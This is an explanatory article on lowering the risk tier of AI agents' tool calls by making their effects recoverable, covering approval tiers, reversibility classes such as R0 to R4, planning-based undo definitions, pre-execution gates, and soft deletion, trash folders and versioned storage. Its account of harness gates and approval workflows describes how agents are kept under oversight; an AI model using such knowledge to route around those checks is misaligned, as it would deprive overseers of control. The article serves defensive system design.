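# Lowering the Risk Tier of an AI Agent's Action by Making Its Effects Recoverable

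## What does it mean to lower an action's risk tier by making it recoverable?

Companies that let AI agents act on real systems usually sort the agents' actions by how much harm each could do, and require a person's approval for the most dangerous. Lowering an action's risk tier by making it recoverable means changing the action so that someone can undo or remedy its effects, then letting it run with less supervision than the original needed. For example, the agent might move a file to a trash folder instead of deleting it, or save a new version of a document instead of overwriting the old one. An email might wait in a queue for a few minutes before it is sent, or an order might stay open to cancellation for an hour. Office software has long offered features like these to people who change their minds, but here they are the reason nobody has to approve the action beforehand.

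### Agents, tool calls and tiers

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf. An agent consists of a large language model, instructions for its behavior, and tools, which are outside programs and services such as a file system, an email account or a customer database.

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, such as delete_file and the location of a file. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and passes the result back, and the model then chooses its next step. The loop repeats until the task ends or the harness reaches a limit. Some tools only fetch information, while others make changes, such as updating a record, sending a message or issuing a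 refund.

This arrangement leaves a gap between the model's request for an action and the action itself, and in that gap the harness can apply a rule. A risk tier is the class in which the rule puts a call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them without approval. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and go ahead, but an operator knows about them. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible, and they wait until a person explicitly consents to that particular call. AWS advises developers to write the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before a call can run, so that the sorting does not depend on the agent following instructions in a document.

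That scheme lets an agent act without approval only if the action is both low-risk and reversible. Making an action recoverable therefore removes one of the two grounds for requiring approval, but a high-risk action still needs it. If an agent can send a company's whole payroll to the wrong account, the call is high-risk even if the bank could get the money back, because the staff would go unpaid in the meantime.

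Deletions, overwrites, sends and purchases are usually in the top risk tier, for different reasons. A deletion may remove the only copy of something. An overwrite also destroys the old content, and it is harder to notice because a file with the right name is still in the right place. Once a message is sent, the recipient has a copy and may have read it. A purchase moves money and prompts the seller to start work on the order. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* singles out financial transactions, data deletion and external communications for its stricter forms of approval. OpenAI suggests rating every tool low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Its examples of high-risk actions are payments, large refunds and cancelling a customer's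 order. Cancelling an order undoes a purchase, but it can also harm a customer who still wanted the goods.

Asking a person to approve every call slows the work and adds less safety than it seems to. Routine work moves only as fast as the reviewer, and an agent can stall indefinitely if the reviewer is away and nobody has set a time limit. Reviewers also stop reading the requests, and AWS warns that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does show that asking rarely changes the outcome.

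### Three ways to make a call less dangerous

The risk of a tool call depends on how likely the call is to be a mistake and how bad the mistake would be. Developers can lower the likelihood with a better model, clearer instructions or automatic checks on the model's requests. Requiring human approval also lowers it, since the reviewer may catch a bad call before it runs.

They can also limit how much one call can affect. An agent might be limited to a single folder, refunds of up to $50, or a short list of addresses it may write to. The money from a mistaken refund may never come back, but the loss is at most $50.

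Making an action recoverable means that someone can later restore what was there, or compensate for the change, by means that exist and can be used in time. The action may still be just as mistaken and may affect just as much. AWS's *Appendix A*, a list of 150 recommended practices for agent systems, has separate entries for guardrails, limiting permissions to the minimum, and designing workflows in stages with incremental recovery.

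In working systems, the approaches are easy to confuse. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon that computes each tool's tier from the parts of the world the tool can reach. A call counts as "tame" and runs without review if the harness can undo it or if a person limited its reach in advance. Writing a file is tame because the harness saves the old contents first. Sending code to a remote repository is tame only because the agent's permission names the repositories it may send to, and the code can't be taken back once sent. Both calls skip review, so a low tier does not by itself mean that a call can be undone.

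Making an action recoverable doesn't improve the agent's judgement. As Eisenach and colleagues put it, "a tame action taken for a bad reason is still tame". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) likewise treats reversibility as separate from an agent's capability limits, the severity of the harm and the model's confidence.

### One deletion, written two ways

Suppose an employee asks an agent that tidies a company's shared drive to remove the old drafts of a contract. The folder holds forty files with similar names, and the agent calls delete_file on the signed version.

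In the tool's original form, the call erases the data. Unless the company keeps a backup elsewhere, the signed contract is gone. A call that could cause that loss belongs in the approve tier.

Now a developer rewrites the tool. It keeps the same name and takes the same inputs from the agent, but it records where the file was and moves it to a trash folder. The agent can put files in that folder, but it has no tool for emptying it and no permission to empty it another way. A week later, a lawyer finds the contract missing and has an administrator move it back.

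The worst outcome has changed from permanently losing a contract to going a week without it and using a few minutes of an administrator's time. The model will still pick the wrong file as often as before, because it is reading the same confusing file names under the same instructions.

Suppose the agent picks the wrong file once in 500 calls, so that 10,000 deletions include 20 mistakes. With the original tool and a reviewer who catches half of them, the company permanently loses ten files. With the trash folder and no reviewer, the agent wrongly removes all 20 files, but people can restore any of them until the trash is cleared. If restoring a file is easy, the trash folder is the better option when people restore a larger share of the wrongly removed files than the reviewer would have saved, even without counting the reviewer's time. If nobody notices the missing files until the trash has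 been cleared, the company permanently loses 20 files instead of ten.

Recoverability here depends largely on the ban on emptying the trash. An agent that can both trash a file and empty the folder can still destroy the contract, with two calls instead of one. This can happen without malice or an attacker, since an agent told to free up storage might well clear a full trash folder first.

Gmail, which agents can use today, shows the same division. It offers programs one call that moves a message to the trash and another that deletes it immediately. Google's reference page for the second call, *Method*, states that "This operation cannot be undone" and recommends the trash call instead. The two calls also need different permissions. Immediate deletion requires full access to the mailbox, whereas a narrower permission named gmail.modify lets a program read, write and send mail but not bypass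 the trash to delete messages permanently. If a developer grants only gmail.modify, the agent cannot permanently delete a message this way, whatever call the model makes. The agent can still send mail, though, and the trash folder cannot retrieve a message that has reached someone else. The lower risk tier therefore applies only to deletion, not to the agent's other actions.

Deleting a file can also be permanent or recoverable, depending on the call. Google Drive's delete call permanently removes a file without moving it to the trash (*Drive.Files.Delete*), while users can restore a trashed file within 30 days, according to Google's developer guide. A tool named delete_file could do either, so a reviewer can't determine its tier from the name alone.

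How far the tier drops depends on which scheme the company follows, and AWS's pages differ. Under the three-tier scheme, the trash version of delete_file could qualify as autonomous, provided the risk is otherwise low. The baseline in AWS's page on critical decisions is more cautious. It lets only read-only operations proceed without approval and requires one reviewer even for a low-risk change, so the rewritten tool would move from the stricter forms of approval to the lightest one. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code. In its auto mode, software decides which calls need checking, and edits to files inside the user's project run without a check. One reason Anthropic gives is that people can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

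### How many calls are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best available count of irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on its models, and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company that asked for approval only at those calls would interrupt its staff far less often than one that asked every time, and it would need even fewer approvals if it made some of those calls recoverable.

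The 0.8% figure is less precise than it looks. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Small labelling errors matter because the rate is so low. If Claude labelled just one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be false alarms. If it missed irreversible calls, the true share would be higher. Claude also saw only the context of the call, so it could not check whether a customer kept backups or reliably tell a real transaction from a test. The count also doesn't measure severity, so a trivial email counts the same as a ruinous one.

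Claude also judged each call separately, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link its customers' requests into sessions. Judging calls this way can miss losses that only appear across a sequence. For example, if a system keeps only one previous version of a file, each of two overwrites looks reversible on its own, but after the second the original can't be recovered.

The sample also leans toward software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the calls. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than deployments, long programming jobs with many file edits count for more than jobs that take a few steps. Programmers already used version control before they had agents, so much of the sample comes from a field that routinely keeps old versions of its work. Emails and payments have no earlier version to restore, so agents that answer customers or settle invoices probably make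 irreversible calls considerably more often than 0.8% of the time.

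## When does an action count as recoverable?

A company needs a definition of undoing before it can sort actions by whether someone can undo them. Research on automated planning offers a precise one. Planning programs find sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, where a state describes everything the program tracks. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable if, whatever state the action is taken in, some plan leads from the resulting state back to the original one. The plan can have several steps. In one of the paper's examples, undoing a flight means refuelling the plane, flying it back and refuelling it again.

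Reversibility matters in planning because an action that can't be undone may leave the program stuck. A company deciding whether to let an agent act unsupervised also needs to know whether the plan for undoing an action is fast and affordable enough, whether the agent is allowed to carry it out, and whether it can do so before someone acts on the mistake.

### What the planning definition leaves out

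Under the planning definition, an action counts as recoverable however long the recovery takes. In *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) built an undo command for Amazon's cloud services. It uses a planner to find the operations that return machines, disks and network addresses to a saved checkpoint. Running a ten-step plan took about 145 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a test machine, but a shop could lose orders while a machine its website depends on is being restored.

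Whether an action counts as recoverable also depends on which properties must be restored. A machine that is stopped and started again can come back with a different network address, so starting it doesn't always fully undo the stop. Weber and colleagues therefore let administrators list the properties that must be restored, and their software checked operations against that list. Someone who resizes a web server can ignore a changed creation date. But if another program connects to the server by its old address, the address has to be on the list, and an operation that passed the check before the address was added may then fail.

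The definition also leaves out cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget, so an action is reversible only if undoing it costs no more than a chosen amount. In the paper's example, each step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Taking an item out of the cart costs 1. Undoing an order means getting back to a cart with the item in it, so the agent must cancel the order, find the item and add it again, for a total of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it instead of canceling the order, and the total is 12.

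The number can rise above 12 without limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it to the cart, forcing another search. In planning theory, the order still counts as reversible, on the assumption that an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. That assumption fails if the product has been discontinued. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action unless its worst-case cost is acceptable.

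A test of 1,871 actions from standard planning problems found a guaranteed way to reverse 889 of them. For 506 of these, the method found had no upper limit on its cost, although a wider search might have found a better one. Nearly all of the 506 came from a single planning problem, so the test shows that a reversible action can be too costly to reverse, but not how often this happens.

A planner can normally use any action in its model, but people and programs in a company each have their own permissions, so a recovery plan may exist that the agent can't carry out. For example, an agent that removes its own account from a project needs an administrator to add the account back.

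Finally, recoverability can depend on whether other people have seen the result. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built a system that could rewind an email server to a time before a mistake, let the operator fix the problem, and then replay the users' later activity. If the fix changed the spam filter, a message that someone had already read might disappear. Brown and Patterson treated such changes as a problem only if a user had already seen the earlier version.

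A planner could handle some of these cases with a fuller model. For example, if the model included the fact that a competitor has read a document, and no action could make that fact false, the disclosure would correctly count as irreversible under the definition. But this works only if someone thinks to add that fact to the model.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi assign each tool call to one of five classes, and the class definitions include several of the missing conditions. Their scheme assumes that the call does what the agent requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctioning tools.

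| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can put the recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Saving a commit in Git, a version control program | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
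| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act without authorization |

The boundary between R1 and R2 separates exact restoration from compensation. Exact restoration returns the affected data or system to its state before the action. Compensation reaches a state that the people responsible accept, without erasing what happened. The difference can be small, as when an agent creates a database table. Deleting the new table usually puts everything back, but if the table numbers its rows automatically, the database program SQLite leaves behind a small internal table. The action is still compensable because most people would happily accept this leftover.

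Daum and colleagues had made a similar distinction in planning. They call an action "rectifiable" if some plan leads to a state where everything that was true before the action is true again, even if other things have become true too. Those extra facts do no harm in the simple planning problems they studied. Elsewhere, an extra fact might be a cancellation fee or an annoyed customer, so there must be a limit on what compensation can leave behind. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi don't treat a refund button as proof that an action is compensable.

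R3 is the least tidy class. It covers actions that need someone else's help to reverse, and also every change to access, credentials or the availability of a service. An agent that gives a colleague access to a folder might be able to withdraw that access a second later, but the action would still be R3. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines two different ideas.

They gave draft labels to 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 203 tools that change something, they placed 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. That irreversible share is far larger than Anthropic's 0.8%, but Anthropic's figure is a share of tool calls rather than of available tools. A rarely used tool counts as much in the list as one that agents use constantly, and each label reflects the broadest thing the tool can do.

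### Three requirements for exact restoration

An action qualifies for R1 only if it meets three requirements. A version history or a copy made before the call must contain the full earlier state. The acting party must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, which records who changed what and when, can meet only the first requirement. Suppose an agent changes an employee's monthly salary from 5,200 to 2,500, and the log records both figures. Anyone reading the log knows what to restore. But the log doesn't give the agent permission to correct the payroll system, and it can't undo a payment of 2,500 that the bank has already made. Many logs don't even meet the first requirement, because they record that someone edited a file but not what the file contained before.

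The trash folder that protected the signed contract may not meet the second requirement, because an administrator had to restore the file. If the agent is the acting party, recovery depends on someone else, so the deletion belongs in R3 and needs approval each time. The developer can fix this by giving the agent a tool that restores files from the trash, but still no tool that empties it. Alternatively, the company could treat the employee who gave the agent its task as the acting party, if that employee can restore files. Either choice can be reasonable, but the label is unclear until the company makes one.

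The third requirement is the only one that nobody can fully check in advance. Before a call runs, the harness can confirm that a copy exists and that the agent has permission to write it back, but whether an outsider will see the change before someone reverses it depends on later events. An R1 label is therefore partly a prediction, best supported by a technical barrier, such as a folder that no one outside the project can open.

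Notifications complicate the third requirement. If an agent edits a shared document, the software may automatically email everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these incidental notifications and classify the edit by whether someone can reverse it. They classify a call meant to deliver content to outsiders as R4, even if the agent can delete the message later. They concede that reviewers who count every notification will assign stricter labels.

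### Why the copy has to come first

A company can move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state itself. Under Waghmare and Sufi's capture rule, the company must declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The harness must confirm that the copy exists before each call. If it can't, the call returns to its original class. In their file trials, an edit with no confirmed copy went back to R4, and the harness withheld it.

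The order matters because an overwrite can leave no trace of what it replaced. Suppose two contracts have different prices and an agent sets both to $500. Afterwards, nothing in the price fields shows which contract was originally $400. Canonaco and colleagues rely on a formal version of this point from earlier planning research. If an action's starting conditions don't fix the earlier value of something it changes, different starting states can become the same state. No single set of undo instructions can then restore them all, even with a larger budget, because the information is missing.

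Scheduled backups don't satisfy the rule by themselves. A nightly backup may lack everything written since it last ran, and a backup that starts after the agent's edit will copy the mistake. If a backup fails, the call returns to its original class, so a full disk or broken backup service leads to more approval requests rather than unprotected edits.

A copy of a private file can justify a lower risk class for changes to that file, but not for a payment, a change to another file or an automated process that the edit triggers. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks that the company has declared a copy and that something has confirmed it. The software doesn't make the copy or verify that it is complete. A company could therefore follow the procedure and still save the wrong file.

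### One irreversible effect is enough

Many calls have several effects. If an agent saves a report in a folder that automatically syncs with a client's computer, the company can restore the old version, but the client may already have the new one. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classifies a call by its most serious effect, so this call is R4.

A sequence of actions should be judged by its least recoverable step. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's calls before they run and scores each step from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). A step with a direct inverse can score up to 1, even if the inverse works only under a stated condition, as long as that condition holds. A step that can only be compensated for loses points for whatever the compensation can't recover. A step that permanently uses something up, or that has an effect outside the system,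 scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its worst step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. If the gate averaged the scores instead, ten fully reversible steps and one irreversible payment would score 0.91 and pass.

Before allowing a call, the gate also looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Kang and colleagues describe this sequence as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. People write the rules the gate relies on by hand, so the score's accuracy depends on how well they know the tools. In tests with six models in three kinds of customer service, the gate improved task scores in eight of the 18 combinations. Those scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented.

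The worst-effect rule also applies when a tool's effects are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect and lower it only for narrowly defined uses. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so the first word isn't enough to justify R0. Their software assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognize. A company can override a label and record its reason, but it can't lower the label of a call that discloses information, because restoring a backup doesn't remove what the recipient has learned.

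### How "Revisable by Design" differs

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes to address a different problem, which is what an agent should do when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. The four classes include "idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, which don't change the outside world. "Compensable" actions have no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable under the new instructions. "Irreversible" actions, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, have no compensation, or none at a tolerable cost.

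An action is "reversible" in this scheme only if an inverse cancels it exactly. Zhai and colleagues write this as

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here a is the action, a⁻¹ is its inverse, and id means doing nothing. Performing the action and then its inverse must leave the world as if neither had happened. One example is creating a file and then deleting it.

The formula sets a strict condition on the final state but doesn't cover who can perform the inverse or who saw the file in between. It also excludes the time and computing power the agent used, which Zhai and colleagues treat as already spent. Their formula for idempotent actions is looser than their description. It requires only that performing an action twice has the same effect as performing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. A developer who relied on the formula alone could put a permanent deletion in the safest class.

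The two schemes disagree most sharply about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class an email that delivers content to an outsider as R4. A second email is enough when a user moves a dinner from Friday to Saturday, but it doesn't help if the agent has sent a patient's medical records to the wrong address. A company deciding which calls may skip approval can't know in advance which kind of email the agent will get wrong, so the stricter class, R4, is the better default.

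Zhai and colleagues also argue that a better planner or a more capable model can't reduce the work needed to undo an action that has already happened. Compensating for an action always takes some work, and if an irreversible action conflicts with new instructions, the agent can't fully follow them. Their proof follows directly from how they define the classes, so it isn't evidence about any real tool, but their practical advice is still sound. Developers have to change the tools to reduce these problems, for example by adding ways to compensate for an action or by moving irreversible steps later in the task.

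In the main experiment, an agent used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports. Partway through, the user made a request that conflicted with something the agent had already done. One version of the agent undid its work back to the first conflicting action, while another undid everything and started again. The first version averaged 3.07 out of five for quality and the second averaged 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. The first discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, and the second discarded 11.41. Correct labels therefore saved a lot of work. But the researchers had labelled the simulated tools in advance, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a label is wrong.

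### How reliable are the labels?

Wrong labels may be common. Waghmare and Sufi reviewed 150 of their 536 tools, including all 31 that the draft list labelled R1. They kept one of the 31 at R1 and rated the other 30 as harder to undo, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Under the suggested policy, an agent relying on the draft labels could have used all 30 without asking first.

The review kept 58 of the 68 labels in R0 and R4, the two ends of the scale, but only 17 of the 80 it rated in the three classes between them. People seem to find it fairly easy to recognize an action that changes nothing or one that nobody can undo. The middle classes depend on assumptions about backups, permissions and observers, and a company uses these classes when it lowers an action's risk tier by making the action recoverable.

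The review doesn't establish that the new labels are right. Its only reviewer was Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, who rated the first nine tools individually and then approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the other 139 tools that received one. The authors had also used AI to draft the original list. The AI made at least one factual error, suggesting R0 for a browser search tool that can also write its results to a file. The result therefore isn't independent agreement, and it could overstate the problem if the AI tended to assume the worst. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to unsettled questions, such as who counts as an observer and who can carry out the recovery.

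Developers' labels for their own tools aren't enough to determine whether an action is recoverable. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or affecting the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own draft classification for 118 of them. No combination of labels translated into R2, because developers can't use them to indicate that a refund or cancellation is available.

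Interfaces can at least show users what a rollback won't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that work by clicking through ordinary software. Before a user rolls anything back, the system lists the steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for. This keeps people from mistaking a partial undo for a complete one, though it doesn't make the underlying labels more accurate.

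### A checklist for three calls

Because a label can be wrong, developers should check each call in the environment where the agent will make it. The table shows this check for an edit to a private file, an update to a shared database and a public post.

| Question | Private file edit | Shared-database update | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a full copy of the earlier state, confirmed before the call? | Yes, if the harness saves the file first | Only if the tool saves the old values | Yes, the page as it was |
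| Can the acting party put it back alone? | Yes | Only with permission to change those rows | Yes, by deleting the post |
| Will outsiders neither see nor act on the change before then? | Yes, if only the user can open the folder | Often not | No |
| If they do, can a further action make up for it at a known cost? | Not needed | Sometimes | No, since nobody can recall what readers know |
| Will there be enough time to recover? | Yes, while the copy lasts | Only until someone relies on the new value | No, once anyone has read it |
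| Resulting class | R1 | R1, R2 or R4, depending on who uses the data | R4 |

The private file edit is in a lower class because of how the file is backed up and shared. Without a confirmed copy, the same edit is R4. If the folder syncs with a client's computer, even a perfect copy isn't enough to lower the class.

The database update is the hardest to classify. Waghmare and Sufi list write_query, a general tool for changing SQLite databases, as R4. The tool makes each update permanent before it returns a result, so the database's rollback command cannot undo it. The researchers could restore the row if they had saved the old values first and nobody had changed it since the update.

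A narrower tool is easier to classify. Suppose an agent can change only a customer's delivery address, and the tool saves the old one. If someone notices a mistake before any person or program outside the agent's control has used the new address, the agent can restore the old one exactly, and the update is R1. If the warehouse has already sent the parcel to the wrong place, correcting the address won't bring it back, but the company can send a replacement at a known cost, so the update is R2. If the parcel contained something irreplaceable, the update is R4. A developer who can't rule out irreplaceable parcels shouldn't give the tool a class below R4 just because the address field is easy to correct.

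The public post, like the file edit, passes the first two checks, because the site has a delete button and the agent can use it. But once someone has read the post, deleting it only stops more people from reading it. To lower the tier, the developer has to replace the call with a different one, such as saving a draft that only the company can see and leaving publication to a person.

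## How do trash folders, version histories and snapshots make deletion reversible?

The first item on the checklist above is a full copy of the earlier state. Developers can provide one by changing the delete call so that it only hides the data, as soft-deletion flags, trash folders and versioned storage do. Or they can leave the call unchanged and keep a separate copy of the whole disk or database, as snapshots and point-in-time recovery do.

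Hidden data is easy to restore one item at a time without affecting anything else, but the protection covers only the calls that the developer changed. A separate copy can also reverse unforeseen damage, such as the loss of an entire table, but restoring it usually discards recent work.

### Soft-deletion flags in a database

Soft deletion marks an item as deleted while keeping its content. In a database, the mark is usually an extra column that holds either a yes-or-no flag or the date of deletion. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, a table of customers could work like this:

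```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id         INT PRIMARY KEY,
  email      TEXT NOT NULL,
  deleted_at TIMESTAMPTZ          -- empty while the customer is live
);

-- "Delete" customer 42
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 42;

-- What the application shows
SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;

-- Restore customer 42
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 42;

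-- Purge, run every night
DELETE FROM customers WHERE deleted_at < now() - INTERVAL '30 days';
```

The deletion writes a date and leaves the rest of the row intact. Queries that exclude rows with a deletion date no longer return customer 42, and clearing the date brings the customer back. The row is permanently removed only if someone schedules a purge. Alex B, in *The challenges of soft delete*, suspects that many projects never schedule one, and describes tables that filled up with millions of soft-deleted rows because an automated tool deleted and recreated its records on every run.

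Microsoft's *Enable Soft Delete in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends soft deletion for databases that AI agents reach through MCP. In its example, the application's account can read, add and update rows in a to-do list but cannot delete them. To remove an item, the application calls a stored procedure (a small program kept in the database) that flags the row as deleted. A security rule then hides flagged rows from that account, while administrators can still see them.

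The same rule prevents an agent that uses that account from undoing its own deletion. A command to clear the flag changes nothing, because the account can't reach the hidden row. An administrator has to restore the row, unless the developer adds a second procedure that restores rows with an administrator's rights.

A deletion flag doesn't protect against overwrites or schema changes, which alter the structure of the database. The account in Microsoft's example can update the table, so a mistaken command could give every item on the list the same title, and the flag would keep no record of the old titles. The flags are also lost if someone drops the table or the whole disk is lost. Restoring a flagged row loses no recent work, because the row never left the table.

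It also makes the rest of the database harder to maintain. Every query has to leave out the flagged rows, and Hall writes in *The hard truth about soft deletion* of never having seen a team where everybody remembered to do this. Programming libraries can add the filter automatically, but a report written directly in SQL needs its own. Developers can avoid relying on memory by putting the filter in the database, either with a security rule like Microsoft's or with a view, a saved query that programs use like a table.

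Unique values cause trouble too. If the table allows each email address only once, customer 42 can't sign up again, because the hidden row still holds the address. PostgreSQL can enforce uniqueness over only part of a table:

```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_live_email
  ON customers (email) WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;
```

Under the new rule, the customer can sign up again. But once a new account is using the address, the database will block the old account from being restored until someone decides which account keeps the address.

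The drawback of soft deletion most likely to hurt a customer is that it leaves linked rows in place. Databases normally protect links with foreign keys, which require a row in one table to point to an existing row in another. If someone permanently deletes a customer who has subscriptions, the database can block the deletion or delete the subscriptions too. Soft deletion only updates the customer's row, so it triggers neither safeguard. *Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) quotes the programmer Brandur Leach's complaint that foreign keys are "effectively lost". A billing program that reads only the subscriptions table could keep charging customer 42 for months.

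Hall describes the opposite problem. Some libraries soft-delete the customer but permanently delete the linked records, unless the developer has set up those records for soft deletion too. Restoring the customer then produces an account with no orders. A developer who tests the restore on a customer without any orders won't notice the problem.

Restoring a record may also take more than clearing its deletion date, because any calls to outside systems made when it was created have to happen again. Alex B worked on restoration code that was always a buggy, partial copy of the code for creating records. The team eventually removed it and sent every restoration through the normal creation route, where old data had to pass the current checks.

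For new projects, Alex B would use a trigger instead of a flag. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically, and this one copies each row to an archive table just before the row is deleted. Live queries then need no filter, a deleted customer's email address can be used again, and foreign keys work as usual. If deleting a customer also deletes their orders, the trigger archives those too and can record which deletion caused it. Restoring the rows requires inserting them again, which is more work than clearing a deletion date.

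For agents, the trigger's advantage is that it covers every ordinary delete command, whichever program sends it, while Microsoft's procedure covers only deletions made through it. The trigger doesn't cover PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command, which empties a whole table without running delete triggers, so the agent's account shouldn't have permission to use it.

### Trash folders and file versions

Google Drive's trash works much like a soft-deletion flag. A program trashes a file by setting its "trashed" field to true, with the same update call that renames a file, and restores it by setting the field to false. Trashing a folder also trashes its contents. Drive records which items someone trashed explicitly, so a program can distinguish the folder an agent trashed from the files inside it. Drive permanently deletes an item after 30 days, or sooner if someone empties the trash.

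When the owner of a shared file trashes it, other people can still open it until it is permanently deleted, according to Google's help page. Colleagues can therefore keep working after an agent trashes a file by mistake, but they may not notice the mistake until the file is gone. Trashing a file also doesn't revoke access for people who should never have received it. The file still takes up storage until it is permanently deleted.

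SharePoint, Microsoft's document service for companies, has two recycle bins. A deleted file goes first to the site's bin. If a user or an agent deletes it from there, it moves to a second bin, from which an administrator can still restore it. The University of Worcester (2021) tells its staff that a file lasts 93 days in total across both bins, and that deleting it from the second one is final.

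SharePoint can also restore a file without putting everything back as it was. Microsoft's *Restore deleted data in SharePoint Online* warns that restoring one file from a deleted folder recreates the folder but not its other contents. If another file now has the old name, SharePoint adds a number to the restored file's name, so a program that looks for contract.docx will open the newer file.

A trash folder helps with an agent's mistakes only if it applies to the calls the agent makes. If only a service's website uses the trash folder, an agent that deletes through the programming interface deletes permanently. Roboflow, a company whose platform trains image-recognition models, avoided this problem when it replaced permanent deletion with a trash folder in May 2026. According to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026), items now go to a 30-day trash whether they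 are deleted through the website, the programming interface or the command line. Deleting a project also cancels any training job still running, so a user who restores the project may have to pay for the training again.

Trash folders hold deleted files, so they can't recover the earlier contents of an overwritten file. File services handle overwrites with a version history, in which each save adds a new version and keeps the old one. A user can restore an old version by making it current, or by downloading it and uploading it as the newest version.

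Version histories can expire sooner than advertised. According to Google's *Manage file revisions*, Drive typically keeps old versions of an uploaded file, such as a PDF, for 30 days, but it can purge them earlier if the file has 100 unprotected versions and someone uploads another. A person would rarely save that many versions in a month, but an agent that saves its work every ten seconds would do so in about 17 minutes, and Drive could then delete the last version a human wrote. Drive lets programs mark up to 200 versions of a file as "Keep Forever", so a harness can protect the original before the agent starts, though protected versions count toward the user's storage limit.

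### Versioned object storage

Companies often keep website images, data exports and backups in object storage services such as Amazon's S3, which hold files in containers called buckets and retrieve them by name. When a bucket has versioning switched on, S3 gives every upload a version ID and keeps earlier uploads with the same name. This lets users recover a file after it has been overwritten or deleted.

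Suppose an S3 bucket holds two versions of report.pdf, A and B, and B is current. If an agent sends a plain delete request, S3 keeps both versions and adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. Anyone who then asks for report.pdf gets a 404 (not found) error. To restore the file, someone sends a delete request with the marker's version ID, which removes the marker and makes B current again.

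An agent restores the file by deleting the delete marker by its ID, and a nearly identical request erases the file. If the agent gives the file version's ID instead of the marker's, it deletes that version, which AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* warns can't be undone. If it leaves out the ID, the request just adds a second marker, according to AWS's *Managing delete markers*, and the file stays hidden until both markers are removed.

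Removing a delete marker requires permission to delete object versions, which also lets the agent erase them for good. AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted* also describes downloading the old version, which requires only permission to read old versions. The agent can then upload the file again under the same name. The bucket stores the same content twice, but this approach is a better basis for a lower risk tier than permission to remove markers, because the agent can undo its own deletion without being able to make one permanent.

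Versioning loses no recent work, as long as the file had finished uploading. It uses more storage than the other ways of hiding data because it keeps every version in full, and AWS charges the normal rate for each one. A 1 GB export that an agent replaces every day takes up about 30 GB after a month. Most companies therefore set lifecycle rules, which permanently remove old versions after a chosen time. Versioning doesn't help if an agent deletes specific versions.

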